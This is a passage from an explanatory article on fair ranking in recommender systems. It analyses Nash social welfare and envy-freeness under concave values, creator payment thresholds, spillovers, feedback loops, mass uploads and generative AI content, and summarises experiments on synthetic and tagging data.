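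The second step compares bundles. A concave curve never rises above its tangent. So Ben's value for Ada's bundle is at most V(Ben), minus his own bundle valued at his slopes, plus her bundle valued at his slopes. His own bundle at his slopes comes to S(Ben) × V(Ben). Hers comes to at most S(Ada) × V(Ben), because Ben's slope for any place is at most its price times V(Ben). Therefore

Ben's value for Ada's bundle ≤ V(Ben) × (1 + S(Ada) − S(Ben)).

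Ada spends at most one coin and Ben spends at least nothing, so the factor in brackets is at most 2.

That inequality also shows that diminishing returns cause envy only when they set in faster for some musicians than for others. S(i) is the percentage by which a musician's value would rise if their whole bundle grew by 1%. If each musician's value for each place grows with the square root of their share of it, everyone spends half a coin, the factor is 1, and nobody envies anybody. A musician whose audience is nearly saturated spends little and can envy one whose audience still has room to grow.

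The theorems also cover ranked lists with several places. Video 1's value for A's places rises in a straight line until it holds one full place and then stays flat, so it is concave. If the places get different amounts of attention, a video's value for a bundle of places is the most it could get from any permitted use of that bundle, which is also concave. In Shah's example, the videos spend 0.015 and 1, so the inequality gives a factor of 1.985, exactly the ratio of 1.995 to 1.005.

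### A proof by swapping

*Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (Tröbst and Vazirani, 2025) proves the same limit without prices, for a matching market in which a lottery assigns each person exactly one good. Garg and colleagues treat this result as a special case of theirs, but Tröbst and Vazirani's argument is shorter and carries over directly to ranked lists.

Suppose Ada's places would be worth more than twice as much to Ben as his own. If the platform swaps the two songs in every list on 1% of visits, the lists are still valid because each song still appears once. Ben's impact rises by more than 1%, and Ada's falls by at most 1%, even if Ben's places are worthless to her. If the swap is made on a small enough fraction of visits, the product rises, so the original ranking can't have maximized it.

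The limit can't be lowered. Tröbst and Vazirani cite an example by Aziz and Brown with two people and two goods. One person wants only the first good. The other values the first at 2 and the second at 1. If the first person gets the first good with probability x, their value is proportional to x and the other person's is 2 − x. The product x(2 − x) is largest at x = 1, so the second person gets the second good for certain and would have exactly twice the value after a swap. The person with an acceptable alternative gets only that alternative, much as video 1 loses B's place because it already has A's.

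The same pattern gives creators an incentive to hide an alternative audience. Tröbst and Vazirani show that nobody can more than double their true value by misreporting their preferences, but that in large markets they can come close. In Shah's example, suppose the creator of video 1 could make it look irrelevant to A. The two videos would then have the same predicted relevance, so each would get half of B's place. A would still see both videos, because there are no others. Video 1's true impact would rise from 1.005 to 1.5 because the platform had underestimated its appeal. NSW would cancel an error that affected all users equally, but this one affects only A.

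### What half envy-free permits

A factor of two is a loose standard if impact means income, because a ranking can meet it even when a creator would earn nearly twice as much from somebody else's places. An item is also no longer guaranteed at least the impact it would get from a random order. When every place is filled, a random order gives an item the average of all the bundles, including its own. If each of the other n − 1 bundles is worth at most twice its own, the item gets at least n/(2n − 1) of its random-order impact. This bound is two-thirds with two items, almost exactly what video 1 gets, and approaches one-half as the catalogue grows. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining* (Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2021) likewise shows that NSW keeps only an approximate version of the equal-share guarantee in matching markets.

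Half envy-freeness doesn't limit differences in exposure, and under NSW a creator who benefits quickly from a little exposure gets only a little. Garg and colleagues show that their bound is tight with an example in which two parties share one good, and a simplified version works for two musicians who share one listener's top place. Ada's value is proportional to her share. Ben benefits mainly from being discovered, so the first 1% of the place is worth 1 to him and each further 1% adds only 0.01. NSW gives Ben 1% of the place and Ada 99%, because another 1% would raise Ben's value by 1% and lower Ada's by slightly more. This allocation is half envy-free because Ben's value of 1 is more than half the 1.98 he would get from Ada's share.

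If the platform had ignored Ben's curve and maximized the product of the two impacts, each musician would have got half of the place and neither would have envied the other. More generally, if a creator's benefit depends only on total impact and always rises with it, a ranking that is envy-free for impact is also envy-free for benefit, however steeply the returns diminish. For lists with one place, a platform therefore keeps the exact guarantee if it leaves this kind of diminishing returns out of its objective, but may lose it if it models them accurately.

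Diminishing returns are harder to ignore when they apply separately to each user. If Lena already hears Ada's song every day, more of Lena's attention is worth little to Ada, though a new listener would be worth a lot. Adding up expected plays therefore overstates the value of places in Lena's ranking, and a ranking that is envy-free by that measure may not be envy-free under the creators' actual values. The platform then needs to use the concave values, for which the best general guarantee for NSW is the factor of two. The proofs also fail when values are not concave, for instance when a creator needs a minimum audience before earning anything.

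### Envy-free equilibria

Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes avoids this envy, because anyone could have bought anyone else's bundle. In Shah's example, the equilibrium gives each video one of A's places at little or no cost and half of B's place. The impacts are 1.5 and 0.51, the same as under a random order.

So the two ideas that agree for additive value can differ for concave value, and neither is clearly fairer. Garg and colleagues show that several equilibria can exist, with very different results for the same party. Suppose 99 musicians each have one devoted fan and gain almost nothing from anyone else, while the hundredth can reach only one listener, Omar. In one equilibrium, every listener's place costs one coin, each of the 99 buys their own fan's place, and the hundredth musician gets all of Omar's. In another, the fans' places are free, so all hundred musicians spend their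 coins on Omar's place and get 1% of it each. Both divisions are envy-free, but NSW selects the first, in which the hundredth musician's impact is a hundred times higher.

Garg and colleagues also prove that when the value of a bundle is the sum of concave values for its separate parts, NSW gives every party at least half of what it would get in its best equilibrium. But an equilibrium, even a unique one, can leave a party with a tiny fraction of its value under NSW. For any concave values, the geometric mean of the parties' values in an equilibrium is still at least 69% of the highest possible, and in Shah's example it is 87%.

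An envy-free division can also be hard to find. Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when value is additive up to a cap on each good. PPAD is a class of problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but no known method that stays fast as the problem grows. Maximizing the product, however, stays easy for any concave values, for the same reason as with additive ones.

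Panageas and colleagues give an informal reason for the difference. In a matching market, both methods need a price for each good and a personal number for each party. For NSW, the personal number is a surcharge on prices, and the optimization produces it along with the prices. In the equilibrium, the personal number is an adjustment to the party's valuations, and no known optimization problem produces it.

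Tröbst and Vazirani prove that finding an envy-free and Pareto-optimal division in a matching market is PPAD-hard, just as finding a market equilibrium is. Their proof starts with a market whose equilibrium is hard to find. It adds many copies of each person, plus chains of extra people whose preferences change in tiny steps from one person's to another's. Any Pareto-optimal division is a market equilibrium for some set of budgets. If the division is also envy-free, neighbours in a chain must have nearly equal budgets, since otherwise the poorer one would envy the richer. The budgets can change only a limited number of times along each chain, so everyone's budget is nearly the same, and the division is close to an equilibrium of the original market. A fast algorithm for finding such divisions would therefore also find equilibria quickly.

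These theorems concern the worst cases of general matching and capped-value problems. Rankings might be easier, because an item's value for a place has the special form of attention times relevance. Still, the difference in computing time can be large in practice. Kroer and Peysakhovich took about 15 seconds on a laptop to divide a year of course seats at Harvard Business School, with 936 students and 93 courses, by maximizing the product. An earlier search for approximate equilibria took around 11 hours on a problem of that size. The comparison somewhat favors NSW, because the equilibrium software was several years older and can handle more complicated preferences.

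The course data also show that a division can be far from an equilibrium and still produce no envy. At the prices implied by the NSW solution, the average student's courses were worth 20% less than the best set within the student's budget. Yet within the precision of the calculation, no student preferred another's allocation.

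## Counterexamples from thresholds, spillovers, feedback and mass uploads

The proofs for additive and concave value move a small amount of exposure from one creator to another and compare the gain with the loss. They assume that this small amount is worth something, that its worth doesn't depend on what else is in the list, that the platform knows its worth, and that each item is a separate claimant. Payment rules, crowded lists, learning from clicks and mass uploads each break one of these assumptions. A swap could then raise a creator's value by far more than the factor of two that concave value allows.

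### Payment minimums

The big payment programs pay nothing below a minimum audience. YouTube shares advertising revenue only with channels that have at least 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past year or 10 million views of Shorts, its short videos, in the past 90 days. It may also run ads on smaller channels, but it keeps the revenue. TikTok requires at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to its *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024), and The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) lists the same figures. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, a track earns royalties in a given month only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to deter cheating.

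YouTube (2026) announced in August that new channels will need 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views to join its Partner Program from February 1, 2027. Channels already in the program will then lose their share of Shorts revenue whenever they drop below 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. According to Search Engine Journal, until February 2027 any channel in the program that has accepted the Shorts terms earns in proportion to its engaged views, however few. YouTube is therefore replacing a nearly additive payment rule for Shorts with a threshold.

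A cash-out minimum is less serious, because it delays payment without cancelling it. YouTube is testing a minimum of $20 instead of $100 (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube tests reduced payment threshold for creators*).

Suppose Ada and Ben are now equally popular, and a program pays each in proportion to their share of total exposure, but pays nothing for a share below 60%.

| Ada's share | Ben's share | Ada's pay | Ben's pay | Product | Who envies |
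|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Ben |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ben |

The even split is envy-free because neither Ada nor Ben would earn anything from the other's half. Any division that pays someone pays only one of them, and the other envies that one. The envy-free divisions are therefore exactly the ones that pay nobody, and none of them is Pareto optimal. The product of their earnings is zero under every division, so NSW scores a division that pays nobody the same as one that pays Ada or Ben. A common tie-breaking rule is to pay as many parties as possible and then maximize the product among those, but here that leaves an arbitrary choice between Ada and Ben.

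Cole and Tao (2019), in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations*, credit Rajiv Vohra with showing that increasing returns can rule out a division that is both envy-free and efficient. Aziz, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations*, prove that deciding whether such a division exists is NP-hard, even if each party's value for each good jumps only once from one level to another. NP-hard means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Their thresholds apply to each good separately, whereas payment programs apply a single threshold to the total.

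Aziz and colleagues also study a weaker guarantee based on the maximin share, which is the most a party could be sure of if it divided the goods into as many bundles as there are parties and then took the worst one. Their method gives each of n parties at least 1/(2n − 1) of its maximin share, provided that adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value. Ada and Ben each have a maximin share of zero, because the smaller of two bundles is always below 60%, so the guarantee holds even if they receive nothing.

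An even split could also fail on a real platform. YouTube reports more than 200 billion Shorts views a day, or about 18 trillion in 90 days, and more than 3 million creators in its program. Dividing these views equally among 3 million creators would give each about 6 million. That is below the coming minimum of 10 million, so nobody would earn money from Shorts. An uneven split could bring at most 1.8 million creators up to the minimum. The actual numbers would differ because many creators in the program make no Shorts, other channels get some of the views, and only some views qualify.

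Nash social welfare and envy-freeness can conflict when only some creators need a minimum amount of exposure. Suppose Ada earns concert income in proportion to her exposure, while Ben earns nothing unless he gets at least 60% of the total. Maximizing Nash social welfare, the product of their earnings, gives Ben 60% and Ada 40%. Both earn something, but Ada envies Ben's larger share. Envy-free divisions give Ada at least 50% but less than 60%, so Ben earns nothing. *Fair Division with Subjective Divisibility (2023)* studies a similar conflict, in which participants differ over whether a fraction of a good is worth anything.

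If Ben needed 90%, the product rule would give it to him, and Ada would value his share at nine times her own. Higher minimums raise this ratio without limit. The swapping proof fails because exchanging the two creators' places on even 1% of visits would drop Ben below his minimum and cost him all his pay.

### Lotteries over whole pay periods

The platform could instead toss a fair coin once and give the winner all the exposure for the whole pay period. Each creator would then expect half of the full pay, and neither would prefer the other's chances. If Ada wins with probability p, the product of the expected payments is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, so maximizing NSW over expected pay also selects the fair coin.

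The swapping proof also works here, because the platform can exchange the two creators' whole bundles in 1% of the draws. The proof doesn't depend on how value grows with exposure. So the lottery with the largest product of expected values is half envy-free before the draw, whatever the creators' payment rules, as long as each creator cares only about its own places and some lottery gives every creator a positive expected value.

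Cole and Tao prove a stronger result, that for any values some lottery is both exactly envy-free and Pareto efficient before the draw. The result requires that swapping any two parties' bundles always produces another permitted division, which holds when every item is eligible for every list. The proof gives each party a weight and picks the lottery with the largest weighted sum of expected values. It then raises the weights of parties with a lot of envy and lowers the others, and a fixed-point theorem shows that some set of weights needs no further change. With those weights nobody envies anyone, because an efficient lottery always leaves at least one party without envy, and that party's weight would still be falling if anyone else were envious.

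Finding such a lottery can be hard. Cole and Tao show that two parties with complicated preferences with diminishing returns over m goods may have to exchange on the order of 2^(m/2) bits of information to find one, which is about a thousand trillion bits for 100 goods. A platform that works from a known payment formula doesn't have this problem, though it may still have to search a huge number of possible divisions.

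After the draw, the loser has nothing and envies the winner. *Best of Both Worlds (2020)* uses this lottery, in which one random party takes everything, to show that an allocation can be envy-free before the draw and leave a great deal of envy after it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations (2021)* points out that a lottery is harder to defend when a fairer outcome was available, as when two people draw lots for two equal items instead of taking one each. Ada and Ben have no fairer alternative, because no division benefits them both.

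*On Interim Envy-Free Allocation Lotteries (2021)* studies the stage of a lottery when each creator has seen their own result but not the others'. With two creators this doesn't help, because the one who loses knows the other won.

The usual standard for goods that can't be split is envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that removing some single good from the other party's bundle would end the envy. Payment minimums make this test nearly meaningless. If the winner holds exactly the 60% of plays needed for payment, removing one play makes the bundle worthless, so the division passes even though the loser earns nothing. If the winner holds every play, the division fails, although the loser earns no less.

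Most recommenders randomize each impression separately, which doesn't have the same effect as a single coin toss. If every visit shows Ada or Ben with equal probability, each still expects 50% of the exposure, but their actual shares stay close to 50% and almost never reach the minimum.

| Impressions in the pay period | Chance that Ada reaches 60% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a billion |
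| One toss for the whole period | 50% |

Both schemes have the same table of probabilities for each place, and the standard NSW optimization uses only that table, so it cannot distinguish a scheme that pays one creator from one that pays neither. Averaging over many visits protects creators when value is additive, but here it leaves both unpaid.

Taking turns avoids the luck, but some views go unpaid because platforms count views over a trailing period. Suppose Ada gets all the exposure for 90 days and Ben for the next 90, and the program counts views from the previous 90 days. Ben doesn't reach the 60% threshold until day 54 of his turn, so three-fifths of all views go unpaid. Year-long turns would reduce that share to about 15%, but each creator would go a year without pay.

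The results for lotteries also assume that creators are risk neutral, meaning they value an even chance of full pay or nothing as much as half pay for certain. A creator who has rent due may well prefer the certain half.

### Spillovers between neighbors

If an item's clicks depend on its neighbors, contrary to the position-based model, then exchanging two items changes what the places themselves are worth.

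Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, study a simple case in which a platform recommends one creator at a time to each user, and the user follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are musicians. Ada is the best, and Ben and Cleo are equally good. Two listeners see Ada first and then Ben, while two others see Cleo first and then Ada. Ben and Cleo have each had two recommendations, with a listener's full attention each time, so neither envies the other's exposure. But Cleo gains two followers and Ben gets none, because his listeners already follow Ada.

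Jaoua and colleagues' remedy is to show every ordered pair of creators to equally many users, so that each creator comes before and after every other equally often. With three creators and six users, the best creator ends up with four followers, the next with three and the last with two, which is the right order. The method doesn't scale easily, because a thousand creators make 999,000 ordered pairs, and each pair needs many users when users sometimes misjudge quality. By the paper's formula, a 95% chance of the right result from one comparison takes 22 users if they judge correctly 90% of the time, and 1,480 if they judge correctly 60% of the time.

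Spillovers can also make the usual test find envy where swapping places would leave the creator worse off. Suppose a star at the top of a page draws 1,000 visitors, and 200 of them also look at the second place, where 30% play a newcomer's song, giving the newcomer 60 plays. The test multiplies the 1,000 visitors logged for the top place by the same 30% and gets 300 plays, so the newcomer appears to envy the star. But if only 100 people would open a page with the newcomer on top, the newcomer would get 30 plays after a swap.

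Research on fair division with externalities, where a party's value depends on what others receive, handles this by changing the definition of envy. As Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities*, one party envies another if it would prefer the allocation with their two bundles swapped and everything else unchanged. By that definition, the newcomer doesn't envy the star, and Ben envies Cleo.

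Some spillovers do not change who envies whom. Suppose Ben always gains a fixed fraction s of what he would have earned from any place that goes to Ada, perhaps because they are in the same band. Exchanging their bundles then changes his total by (1 − s) times the difference between the bundles' values to him without the spillover, so for any s below 1 he envies her exactly when he would have without it. Deligkas and colleagues prove that a class of such cases is equivalent to division without externalities. This equivalence is for envy, but the Nash product includes the shared gains, so maximizing it may still lead to a different division.

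Externalities generally weaken the guarantees. Without them, there is always a way to divide goods that can't be split that is envy-free up to one good. A stricter version requires that removing any good, not just the most valuable one, ends the envy. With externalities, a division that passes the stricter test may not exist, and Deligkas and colleagues prove that deciding whether one does is NP-complete even with three parties, or with only six different values.

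Lotteries don't solve this as neatly as they solve the problem of payment minimums. Without spillovers, if Ada and Ben envy each other, exchanging their bundles helps both and harms nobody, so an efficient division never contains mutual envy. With spillovers, the exchange might harm Cleo by putting a stronger song above hers. Both Cole and Tao's proof and the swapping proof of the factor-of-two limit depend on third parties being unaffected.

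Deligkas and colleagues' model is also simpler than a real list. It adds up a separate effect for each pairing of a good with a possible holder. With 50 items and 100 places, that already takes 5,000 numbers per item, compared with 100 without spillovers. The model leaves out combined effects, such as a neighboring item that halves another item's clicks near the top of the list but has no effect further down.

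### Relevance that depends on earlier exposure

NSW takes as input a relevance score for every user and item, and a working platform derives those scores from earlier recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on logs can systematically underestimate creators who got little exposure in the past, which gives them less exposure in future. They conclude that enforcing fairness at a single moment may not work, because continuing feedback can bring the disparities back.

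Under NSW, the damage this does depends on the type of error. If the model halves Ben's predicted relevance to every listener, his share doesn't change. He is still shown to Omar, and Omar's clicks soon show that the prediction was too low. Under merit-proportional exposure, the same error reduces Ben's exposure, so the model gets less data to correct it.

The contrast is sharper with a crude model that counts clicks without dividing by the number of times each song was shown. Suppose that all listeners agree, that Ada's relevance is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.7, and that they start with equal exposure. If exposure is proportional to the last round's clicks, the ratio of Ada's exposure to Ben's is multiplied by 8/7 each round, and Ada has 79% of the exposure after ten rounds. Under NSW each of them keeps half, because the error multiplies all of a song's scores by the same factor, which doesn't change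 the NSW allocation.

Errors in the predictions for particular listeners are worse under NSW, since it tends to give each song to only some listeners. Suppose Ada's relevance is still 0.8 to Lena and 0.5 to Omar, and Ben's is still 0.4 to Omar. Ben's true relevance to Lena is 0.9, but the model has rarely shown him to her and predicts 0.3. NSW maximizes the product of predicted impacts, so it gives Lena's place to Ada and Omar's to Ben, as in the original example.

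| | Ben's share of Lena's place | Ben's share of Omar's place | Ben's true impact | Ada's true impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSW with the wrong prediction | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Random order | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| NSW with true relevance | 81% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Ben would get 0.9 in Ada's place, more than double what he has. But the platform never shows Ben to Lena, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the 0.3 estimate, and an auditor who uses predicted relevance will keep finding no envy. To correct such errors, the platform has to show some items to listeners for whom they don't look like the best choice, and the plain NSW objective doesn't reward this.

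Even a small accident can have lasting effects in this way. Suppose that Ada's and Ben's songs are equally good for both listeners, but in the first month Lena happened to see Ada's 55% of the time and Omar saw Ben's 55% of the time. If the model treats raw click counts as relevance, NSW gives all of Lena's place to Ada and all of Omar's to Ben. Neither creator loses impact for now, but each has lost one of two possible listeners by chance.

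*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) measures envy by parties' true values when the method for dividing the goods uses only noisy estimates of them. If the true values and the errors are both random and have the same distributions for every party, then giving each good to the party with the highest estimate is very likely to be envy-free when there are many goods. This holds despite the noise because the goods a party receives are still, on average, worth more to it than the goods that go to others.

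Whether the errors are independent matters more than their size. Suppose two musicians hold 1,000 places each and the model's predictions are off by about 0.01 plays per place. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and a comparison of the two bundles is typically off by about half a play. If every error favors the same musician, the comparison is off by about 20 plays. Feedback tends to produce errors that favor one side, because the model is likely to underestimate many users' interest in a creator who was underexposed last month.

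Dang and colleagues also give a method for cases where a good's true values become known as soon as someone receives it. Its bound on envy still contains a term proportional to the number of goods times the largest error, so it doesn't rule out errors that keep accumulating. The method also requires more information than a recommender has. When a recommender shows Lena a song, it records her response to that song but not how she would have responded to the others.

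Exposure also builds an audience. In Jaoua and colleagues' model of a popularity-based recommender, the chance of recommending a creator is proportional to one plus the creator's number of followers. When two creators start with none, whoever gets the first follower has a two-thirds chance of the next recommendation. Jaoua and colleagues call an outcome fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator has at least the third-largest following. With the popularity-based recommender, the creator who fared worst got a fair outcome in only 57% of simulation runs. Starting with the ordered pairs raised that to at least 80%. The model assumes that all users agree on quality.

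A play in a musician's first week can be worth more than the same play two years later, because it brings followers who lead to further plays. The impact formula counts the two equally. Two musicians with identical impact over a year may therefore end it with very different prospects if one received that impact earlier.

### What engagement leaves out

Even perfect click predictions wouldn't determine what exposure is worth to a creator. Suppose Ben's original relevance, 0.3 to Lena and 0.4 to Omar, is exactly right. Lena lives in the town where Ben performs and sometimes buys tickets, so a play from her is worth three times as much to him as a play from Omar. Exposure to them is therefore worth 0.9 and 0.4 to him, the same as in the example with the wrong prediction. He again gets Omar's place, though Ada's would more than double his value, and this time no click data could reveal the mistake.

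Multipliers that apply to all of a creator's plays cancel, so problems arise only when the gain per click differs between users. Payment rules create such differences, which means two users who are equally likely to click can bring a creator different amounts of money. According to YouTube's *What are qualified watch hours and Shorts views* (2026), hours spent on Shorts don't count toward the minimum for long videos, and Shorts views count only if they are engaged views. TikTok pays only for videos longer than a minute. Its formula is based on originality, play duration, search value and engagement, with an extra reward that depends on how much advertising the account's community watches.

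Engagement can be high even when exposure harms the creator. A teenager's video about an illness might attract thousands of mocking comments, which a model trained to predict comments would count as a success. The formulas for NSW require every value to be zero or more, so they have no natural way to represent exposure that leaves a creator worse off.

### One creator with many items

Saito and Joachims's rule treats each item as a separate party. Suppose that 100 creators have one song each and that all listeners like the songs equally. NSW gives each song 1% of the exposure. If one creator uploads 100 more copies of their song, each of the 200 items gets 0.5%. That creator's 101 items then get 50.5% of all exposure, and every other creator's exposure is halved. The at-most-one constraint doesn't prevent this, because the copies count as different items.

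None of this violates the item-level guarantees, since no song envies another and every song gets exactly its random-order impact. In longer lists, the copies would even tighten the bounds on envy, because every item would have close substitutes.

A creator can gain exposure even by uploading poor tracks. Suppose the original songs have a relevance of 0.8 and the creator adds 100 tracks with a relevance of 0.01. When listeners agree, relevance doesn't affect how NSW divides exposure, so the poor tracks get half of it and the listeners' average value falls from 0.8 to about 0.4.

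| Rule | Uploader's share before | After 100 equal copies | After 100 poor tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSW, one budget per item | 1% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| α-NSW with α = 1, one budget per item | 1% | 50.5% | 2.2% |
| NSW, one budget per creator | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| α-NSW with α = 1, one budget per creator, relevance added up over items | 1% | 50.5% | 2.2% |

The obvious fix is to multiply the creators' total impacts instead of the items'. Each creator then has one coin to spend however many items they own, so uploading copies gains them nothing. With one place per listener, the price proof shows that no creator envies another. A platform could easily undo this, as the last row of the table shows. In the most direct extension of α-NSW, a creator's income depends on the total relevance of all their items, so uploading copies raises it again. Using average relevance would avoid the problem, but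 would reward creators for deleting their weaker songs.

Counting by creator also requires redefining dominance over uniform ranking. A random order of the 200 songs would give the uploader 50.5% of the exposure, far more than the repaired rule does. The uniform-ranking floor makes sense only if the platform picks a creator at random first and then one of that creator's songs.

Uploading copies can still benefit a creator when users look at several places. In Shah's example, video 1 could fill only one of user A's two places and had an impact of 1.005. If its creator uploads a copy, the two versions can fill both places, and the creator's impact rises to 2. Video 2 gets all of B's place and loses almost nothing, and the envy disappears. But the gain is not real, because the formula assumes that A values the video as much the second time as the first. Limiting each creator to one place per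 list would remove this gain.

An honest creator with many good songs also has only one coin. Suppose Ada, from the original example, releases a second song that raises her relevance to Omar from 0.5 to 0.9. Under NSW by creator, her impact rises only from 0.80 to 0.85, because her coin now buys 6% of Omar's place. A platform that wants more good songs might consider that too small a reward for her work.

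The rule also depends on knowing who the creator is. Somebody who opens 101 accounts gets 101 coins, so counting by creator replaces the incentive to upload copies with an incentive to register new identities. Payment programs do some identity checks. YouTube requires two-step verification and a linked payment account, and Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* lists a real name and date of birth among TikTok's conditions. But these checks apply to creators who want to be paid, and an account can take up exposure without being paid.

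Platforms have also used payment minimums to discourage mass uploads. A creator who gets 50,000 streams on one recording earns royalties, but one who spreads them evenly over 100 recordings gets 500 on each and earns nothing. Spotify says its minimum further deters schemes that upload hundreds or thousands of tracks and earn a little from each. It says tracks with 1,000 streams a year or fewer earned an average of $0.03 a month and made up 0.5% of streams. It also says this money, tens of millions of dollars a year, now goes to tracks above the minimum. TikTok says its formula rewards engaging content instead of favoring accounts with an excessive number of videos. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Partner Program requirements 2026* dates YouTube's stricter review of mass-produced and AI-generated uploads to July 2025.

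These measures protect royalties more than listeners' attention. A track below Spotify's stream minimum earns nothing, but it still takes a play from the track it displaces in a listener's queue. The minimum also denies royalties to an honest beginner with 900 streams.

Generative AI makes uploads nearly free, and the extra items needn't be copies. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who either make something in their own niche at a cost or use an AI system for free without controlling what it produces. An item's earnings depend on the ratio of audience to items in its part of the market. Suppose earnings grow with the square root of that ratio, half the audience likes mainstream content and half likes a niche, and 80% of the AI system's output is mainstream. If every creator uses it, a mainstream item earns 21% less than it would in a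 balanced market and a niche item earns 58% more. Total engagement drops by about 5%.

The niche stays short of content even though it pays better. An AI-generated item costs nothing to make and earns 0.95 on average, where 1 is the earnings in a balanced market. A handmade niche item earns 1.58, so it is worth making only if it costs less than the 0.63 difference. Each creator in the model can upload only one item, so the shortage comes entirely from what the AI system tends to produce, and mass uploads would be an additional effect. Chaimanowong warns that paying creators in proportion to volume could encourage them to mass-upload AI-generated content unless the platform could reliably detect it. The paper proposes a payment scheme that works without detection, but the scheme depends on how creators respond.

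The platform may also produce content. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform whose own AI system learns from the work that creators share with it, and whose users divide their attention in proportion to quality. If every creator shares everything and the system's output has half the total quality of the human work, the system takes a third of all attention. Under NSW by item, the platform's share would grow with the number of items it generated. If NSW instead counted the platform as one creator among 101, it would get about 1%. If the rule covers only outside creators, the platform can still decide how much exposure they have to share.

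## Tests on synthetic and recorded data

Saito and Joachims also compared their rule with the alternatives, first on synthetic markets and then on two public datasets. The basic synthetic market has 100 users and 50 items. Users look at five positions, and attention falls from 1 at the first to 1/5 at the fifth. The rules rank items using relevance scores with a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, and the evaluation uses the true relevance. Since these 2022 experiments, other groups have run the rule faster, at larger scale and on dating data.

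### Markets with popular items

Saito and Joachims varied how much the users agree. Each relevance score is a weighted average of a random number for each user-item pair, which represents personal taste, and a popularity term. For 70% of the items, the popularity term follows the formula from Theorem 3.4, in which all users rank the items in the same order and differ only in how interested they are. For the other 30%, the formula takes the users in reverse order, so those least interested in the first group of items are most interested in the second.

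When relevance depends on popularity alone, 80% of items lose more than 10% of the impact they would have in a random order if items are sorted, and 40% lose that much under merit-proportional exposure. Under Nash social welfare, almost no items lose that much, and nearly all gain more than 10%.

The reversed items matter a lot here because NSW can't improve on random order when all users agree on how the items compare. With two groups of items that appeal to different users, NSW can give each item more exposure to the users who prefer it. Without the errors in the scores, the price argument implies gains over random order of about 23% for each of the 35 items in the larger group and about 100% for each of the 15 in the smaller one.

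How much value users lose also depends on how much popularity shapes their tastes. When tastes are purely personal, sorting, merit-proportional exposure and NSW give users almost the same value. As popularity gains weight, sorting and merit-proportional exposure give users more value, because they can show popular items to everyone, while NSW gives them less. When popularity alone determines tastes and there are no errors, NSW gives users a little over half the value that sorting does, and random order gives a little over a third. NSW falls this far behind sorting because it shows every item in a group equally often, regardless of merit.

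α-NSW with α = 1 is a compromise. It produced over 40% less envy than merit-proportional exposure at every level of popularity tested, and user value was only about 4% lower even when popularity was all that counted. That 40% is a reduction from a rule that produces a lot of envy in such markets, so some envy remains.

Plain NSW stayed almost free of envy with longer lists, more items and attention that drops off more steeply. Envy also stayed low as the errors in the scores grew, but those errors were independent of each other, unlike the ones that feedback tends to produce.

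### Tags in place of songs

The two public datasets, Delicious and Wiki10-31K, come from research on automatic tagging and consist of documents and their tags. Saito and Joachims treated each document as a user and each tag as an item, so a document's tags are the items relevant to that user. They sampled 100 tags, trained a simple model to predict which tags fit, ranked the tags by its predictions and evaluated the rankings against the true tags. The model scored a correct tag above an incorrect one 81% of the time on Delicious and 87% on Wiki10-31K.

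NSW was again almost envy-free, even though it relied on these imperfect predictions. The compromise did less well than in the generated markets. On Delicious, α = 1 served users slightly better than merit-proportional exposure did and spread impact more fairly relative to random order, but it produced more envy. Saito and Joachims answer that a platform can reduce the envy by changing α, so it would have to tune α on its own data.

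These datasets test whether the method can handle a trained model's errors. They provide little evidence about effects on creators, because tags earn no income and no users browsed the lists.

### Faster computation

Saito and Joachims solved the problem with general-purpose optimization software, which becomes slow as the market grows. Yuki Uehara and colleagues at the University of Tsukuba and several companies, including the online flea market Mercari, replaced it with a much faster method in *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024).

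The Sinkhorn algorithm turns any table of positive weights into a valid table of probabilities. It scales each row to the right total, then each column, and repeats until both are right. Suppose two songs compete for two places, with weights of 4 and 1 for the first song and 1 and 1 for the second. Scaling the rows gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the first song and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, but the first column now adds up to 1.3. After a few more rounds, the table settles at 2/3 and 1/3 for the first song and 1/3 and 2/3 for the second.

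Because any weights produce a valid ranking, the program can adjust them to raise the product of impacts without checking the constraints at each step. A graphics processor can rescale every user's table at the same time, so the computing time hardly grew with the number of users. Uehara and colleagues report that their method ran about 1,000 times faster than the commercial software Mosek and found rankings of similar quality. The graphics processor accounted for about a factor of ten of that speedup.

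The largest market in the quality tests had 1,000 users, 500 items and ten visible places, which requires computing 5.5 million probabilities. A platform with a million users and 100,000 songs would need about a trillion. It could reduce that number by first shortlisting songs for each user, but a song on nobody's shortlist would get no exposure, and maximizing Nash social welfare could not change that.

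### Dating platforms

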